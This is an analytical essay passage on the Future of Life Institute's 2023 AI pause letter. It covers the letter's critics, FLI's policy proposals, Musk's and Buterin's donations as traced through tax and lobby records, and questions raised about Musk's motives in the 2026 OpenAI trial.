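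Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A machine that matches professionals on two in five paid projects is competing with humans in the ordinary sense. FLI exaggerated what GPT-4 could do, but it was right about where AI was heading, and the critics who called such systems imaginary underestimated how soon they would exist.

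This doesn't refute the argument about meaning in Stochastic Parrots, because a client can be happy with work whether or not anything understood it. It also doesn't make the harms the critics listed less serious. If anything, machines that can do paid work give their owners more of the power that Bender and Gebru worried about.

Bender has not softened her criticism. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject both promises of an AI utopia and predictions of an AI apocalypse, much as the DAIR statement did.

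### FLI on present harms and concrete measures

FLI answered "Absolutely not" when its FAQ raised the question of whether the letter meant that it was unconcerned about present harms. It listed discrimination and bias, misinformation, concentrated economic power, effects on labour, weaponisation and environmental damage, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act among other measures. Fox Business quotes an earlier wording in which FLI "acknowledge and reaffirm these harms". The present version calls them "deeply concerning" and adds that they "merit work to solve", evidently because someone at FLI thought the earlier wording was too weak. The letter itself doesn't mention bias or the environment, which are two of the main subjects of the first paper in its footnote.

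The Future of Life Institute gave a fuller answer on 12 April in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which begins with misinformation and discrimination and turns the letter's brief list into proposals that a legislator could use. Outside auditors would have to certify general-purpose models, and other systems likely to affect people's rights, before release. Companies would need to complete a risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of computing power. Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. National agencies would record incidents such as a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition.

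FLI's paper did propose concrete measures, although it appeared about two weeks after Xiang's article. It also brought FLI closer to the DAIR authors, who wanted companies to answer for what their products did. Both groups called for watermarking, but their proposals differed. FLI's mandatory watermark goes into the model, so that its owner can trace a leak. Bender and colleagues had in mind synthetic text and images, for which FLI recommended research and standards, along with laws that make chatbots identify themselves.

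The biggest gap is training data, which Luccioni and the DAIR authors all wanted companies to disclose. FLI opens its paper by quoting a complaint that nobody knows what these systems are trained on, yet none of its seven recommendations would require companies to tell the public. The paper also doesn't address the pay and conditions of data workers.

FLI kept trying to bridge the divide. In October 2023, it published a joint letter with the youth group Encode Justice, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, asking for three U.S. policies to address both present harms and emerging threats. But Gebru's dispute was also about who gets to define the problem. She signed another open letter, reported in Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*. Its signers complained that technology executives and their publicists had shaped coverage of AI's risks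 for too long, while the harms fell disproportionately on the signers' own communities.

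## Elon Musk's money and the question of motive

Critics linked Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, to FLI more often than any other technology executive. Xiang mentions his funding of FLI once, in a sentence reporting that he "donated $10 million to the institute in 2015" and had "expressed longtermist beliefs". Xiang doesn't explain what the money was for or who else had funded FLI in the eight years since.

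### The $10 million

According to the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) current *Finances* page, Musk provided the seed money for "the world's first academic grant program in AI safety". So the gift that Xiang mentions paid for academic research, years before FLI wrote the pause letter.

It is hard to find $10 million from Musk in FLI's accounts. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which collects figures from American charities' tax returns, shows contributions of only $2.1 million for 2015. FLI had not collected $10.4 million from all its donors until the end of 2018, and some of that came from donors other than Musk. Open Philanthropy is a large funder, and its *Future of Life Institute* lists grants to FLI of $100,000 for 2017 and $250,000 for 2018.

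Musk most likely paid in instalments, or sent some of the money through another charity. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile on a website about nonprofits, names the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as a funder, and such foundations often pass on money for wealthy donors. It is also possible that Musk promised $10 million and FLI received less.

Either way, Musk mattered a great deal to FLI in its early years. FLI had received about $13.5 million in total contributions by the end of 2020, and $10 million would be roughly three-quarters of that. Musk was probably its main donor by then.

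### Buterin's much larger gift

In 2021, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave FLI cryptocurrency that InfluenceWatch values at $665.8 million. The Musk Foundation gave €3,531,696 (about $4.2 million) that year, PC Gamer reported.

The tax data do not include donors' names, but ProPublica lists total contributions of $670,530,459 for 2021, which is within about $550,000 of the two gifts combined. On these figures, Buterin gave roughly 160 times as much as Musk's foundation, which supplied about 0.6% of the year's contributions.

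| Years | Contributions from all donors | Known large gifts |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | $13.5 million | Musk, up to $10 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | Buterin, $665.8 million; Musk Foundation, $4.2 million |
| 2022 | $21,898 | none |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | one unnamed individual, $600,000 |

Buterin's gift was worth less in cash than on paper. FLI recorded losses of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and another $90 million in 2022, which would leave about $450 million if all the losses came from his tokens. Buterin estimates that FLI cashed out about $500 million, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, though he had expected the gift to raise no more than $10–25 million. Even $450 million is more than thirty times the total Musk is known to have given.

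In 2022, the year before it published the letter, FLI received less than $22,000 from all its donors. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), FLI's entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, also shows that FLI declared no gift above €20,000 for 2022. FLI still had $11.6 million in net assets at the end of that year. If it wanted to please Musk in March 2023, it was because of past gifts or in the hope of new ones, since it wasn't relying on his money at the time.

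### Why the register pointed to Musk

PC Gamer called the Musk Foundation FLI's "largest listed donor" for 2021. The word "listed" matters because the figure came from the EU Transparency Register, where organisations that lobby European institutions declare their funding, and Buterin's gift evidently did not appear there as a donation for that year.

FLI's later declarations suggest a reason. InfluenceWatch, citing the EU register, reports that FLI declared $624,714 in income for 2023. But FLI's financial statement for the same year lists $4,874,714 in donor contributions. The difference is exactly $4.25 million, which looks like a transfer from the endowment FLI built from Buterin's gift. FLI apparently didn't count this as new income because it regarded the money as already its own.

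Something similar happened a year later. An older version of the Future of Life Institute's funding page, also titled *Finances*, lists FLI's 2024 income from "individual and new donors" as $85,000, while its tax return shows contributions of $21.1 million. If FLI also kept the endowment separate when it filled in the register for 2021, Musk's foundation would have topped a list that left out more than 99% of the money. This is a guess, but it fits what FLI did afterwards.

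The registers can still mislead people. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) shows that nearly all of the €38.5 million in gifts FLI declared for 2025 came from the Lightcone Foundation, with no restrictions on its use. On its funding page, FLI attributes the gap between its income and spending that year to "our funds functioning as an endowment", so Lightcone probably holds money that originally came from Buterin. FLI granted $372.7 million to charities in 2022, which would explain how so much of that money left its own accounts. Someone who looked only at the German register would think Lightcone was FLI's main benefactor and would miss Buterin again.

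### From "donated" to "primary donor" and back

Xiang's sentence about the money was one of the more careful versions, since it gave an amount and a year. AFP called FLI "Musk-funded", which is true of its past but suggests that Musk was still funding it. Reuters went further and called the Musk Foundation FLI's primary donor, but later corrected this to "a major, not the primary donor". InfluenceWatch cites the story with a date of 5 April, so the original wording may have stood for five days.

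The correction was right, because by the end of 2022 Musk and his foundation had given at most about 2% of everything FLI had received. Calling him a "major" donor is still fair, since few others gave millions and FLI might not have survived its first years without him. But Reuters kept "Musk-backed campaign" in its headline, which a reader could take to mean that Musk had signed, funded or started the letter.

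Much of the argument about Musk depends on confusing the fact that he funded FLI with suggestions that he shaped the letter or signed it to hold back a competitor. The records of his donations cannot establish either of these claims.

### Whether Musk shaped the letter

Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. This is consistent with FLI's FAQ page, which lists Bengio and Russell among the people its staff consulted but does not mention Musk as one of them.

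FLI also denies that donors set its positions. The current version of its funding page makes an exception of sorts for Jaan Tallinn, a past donor who has been on the board since FLI began and has one of the five directors' votes. It then says, "No other donor past or present influences FLI's positions." The older version simply excepted Tallinn from the statement that donors had no influence.

FLI now also rules out money from companies that are trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any task. "This includes Anthropic, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any other AI company," it states. (The name reflects the fact that Musk's AI company, xAI, has become part of SpaceX, as Seetharaman, Bensinger and colleagues (2026) reported for Reuters.) The older page had the general rule but named no companies, so someone at FLI evidently wanted to make the distance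 from Musk clearer. But the rule covers only companies, so its wording would not have stopped FLI from accepting Musk's gifts, which came from him and his foundation.

These are all FLI's own assurances, and an organisation under suspicion would be likely to give them whether or not they were true. Buterin's case offers some outside support. He gave far more than Musk, yet BingX reports that he no longer feels closely aligned with FLI, because it moved from a broad programme on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI. If FLI let donors choose its positions, it would presumably have followed his wishes first.

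Margaret Mitchell's complaint that the letter set priorities that benefit "the supporters of FLI" is harder to answer, because it could be true even if Musk wrote none of the letter. Donors can fund people who already agree with them. Musk paid for research on AI safety in 2015, and FLI, which distributed the money, was still warning about AI eight years later. His funding gave him some influence, as most philanthropy does, but it doesn't show that he chose the pause, the threshold or the timing.

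Russell is the only person connecting Musk to the drafting, and his known connection to Musk came three years after the letter. In 2026 he was Musk's only expert witness on AI technology in a lawsuit against OpenAI, according to PoweredbyAI's *Elon Musk’s only AI expert witness at the OpenAI trial*, a copy of a TechCrunch report. Russell had studied AI for decades, so he was an obvious person for both FLI and Musk's lawyers to ask. His testimony is very weak evidence that Musk was involved in drafting the letter.

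### xAI and the competitor theory

People were already speculating about Musk's motives in the week the letter came out. Tegmark found it "quite hilarious" that some thought Musk was trying to slow down the competition, and told Reuters, "This is not about one company." The public knew then that Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms in 2018. In late February, about a month before the letter, The Information reported that he had approached AI researchers about forming a lab to develop an alternative to ChatGPT, and other outlets repeated the story. The incorporation of xAI was not yet public.

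Musk launched xAI in 2023 as a competitor to OpenAI, Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*. Accounts differ on whether the company existed when he signed the letter. Press reports of a Nevada filing put its incorporation on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter. But The Verge wrote in its live coverage of the OpenAI trial, which Techyes reproduces in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, that Musk signed "shortly before he incorporated his own xAI".

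The Nevada date is probably the right one. A company's filing is better evidence of when it began than a passing remark in a live blog. The same blog post also reports that OpenAI's lawyer asked why Musk didn't disclose the company, which makes more sense if it already existed. The order makes little difference to the question of motive, because even in The Verge's version, Musk was close to founding an AI company when he asked other AI companies to pause.

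A pause could have helped xAI. On its FAQ page, the Future of Life Institute said the pause would affect "a very small pool of actors" able to train systems beyond GPT-4. xAI had only just begun and was not one of them, so it could have spent the six months hiring staff and buying computers while OpenAI paused. In answer to a question about rival countries, FLI argued that six months was too short for others to catch up. The same argument applies to companies, and xAI almost certainly could not have caught up with OpenAI by the autumn, but it would still have benefited from a smaller gap.

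The theory has two weaknesses. Musk had long worried about AI, and he was funding safety research in the year he helped found OpenAI, when he had no quarrel with it. He also told people he didn't expect a pause to happen, as Fortune reported in June 2023. If he expected the letter to fail, he wasn't relying on it to stop a competitor, although he might still have liked the bad publicity it brought them. It is quite possible that Musk was afraid of what OpenAI might build and also wanted to build it first.

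### The subpoenas and the trial

Musk sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the company's charitable mission. The lawsuit gave OpenAI a reason to look for connections between Musk and its critics. While fighting the case in 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to FLI and other nonprofits. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven recipients, all of which had criticised OpenAI, and reported that OpenAI suggested they were connected to Musk in some way. The nonprofits called the demands overly broad and saw them as intimidation. One of them, the San Francisco Foundation, said it had criticised OpenAI because it works in philanthropy and OpenAI is in effect one of the largest nonprofits in history.

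A subpoena shows what a company's lawyers hope to find. In FLI's case, the lawyers at least had a real donor relationship to ask about, but the subpoena seems to have produced no evidence that Musk directed the letter.

The letter came up when the case reached a federal court in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, asked Musk why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signers, according to the Verge coverage that Techyes carries. The exchange probably took place on Thursday 30 April, because Savitt had just asked whether xAI had made its advanced models open source, and Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports those questions on that day. Neither its report nor Ortutay's mentions the letter, so The Verge is the only source for the exchange.

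Musk's answer is beside the point. Nobody had to obey the letter, but its influence came from the standing of its signers, and Musk was the most famous of them. Readers who knew he was founding a rival to OpenAI would have had good reason to discount his signature. His answer weakens the idea that he saw the letter as a serious way to stop OpenAI, but it also makes him seem not very committed to a pause.

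When Musk's lawyer complained that OpenAI was trying to keep the risk of extinction from the jury, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers replied that it was "also ironic that your client is developing the same technology", Piedmont Exedra reported. In closing, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked why Musk had not set up his own AI company as a nonprofit if he thought the technology needed one, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May because Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on why he had signed the letter.

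Musk had a commercial interest in a pause, and the public knew only part of it, from press reports of his plans. This would count against FLI as well only if someone there had known more about xAI than the press did and kept quiet, or had written the letter to suit xAI, and no evidence of either has come to light. Savitt's question was for Musk, who knew what he was planning. FLI may simply have been at fault for not asking its best-known signers whether they were about to join the commercial AI race it was asking the public to distrust. The February reports gave it a good reason to ask Musk.
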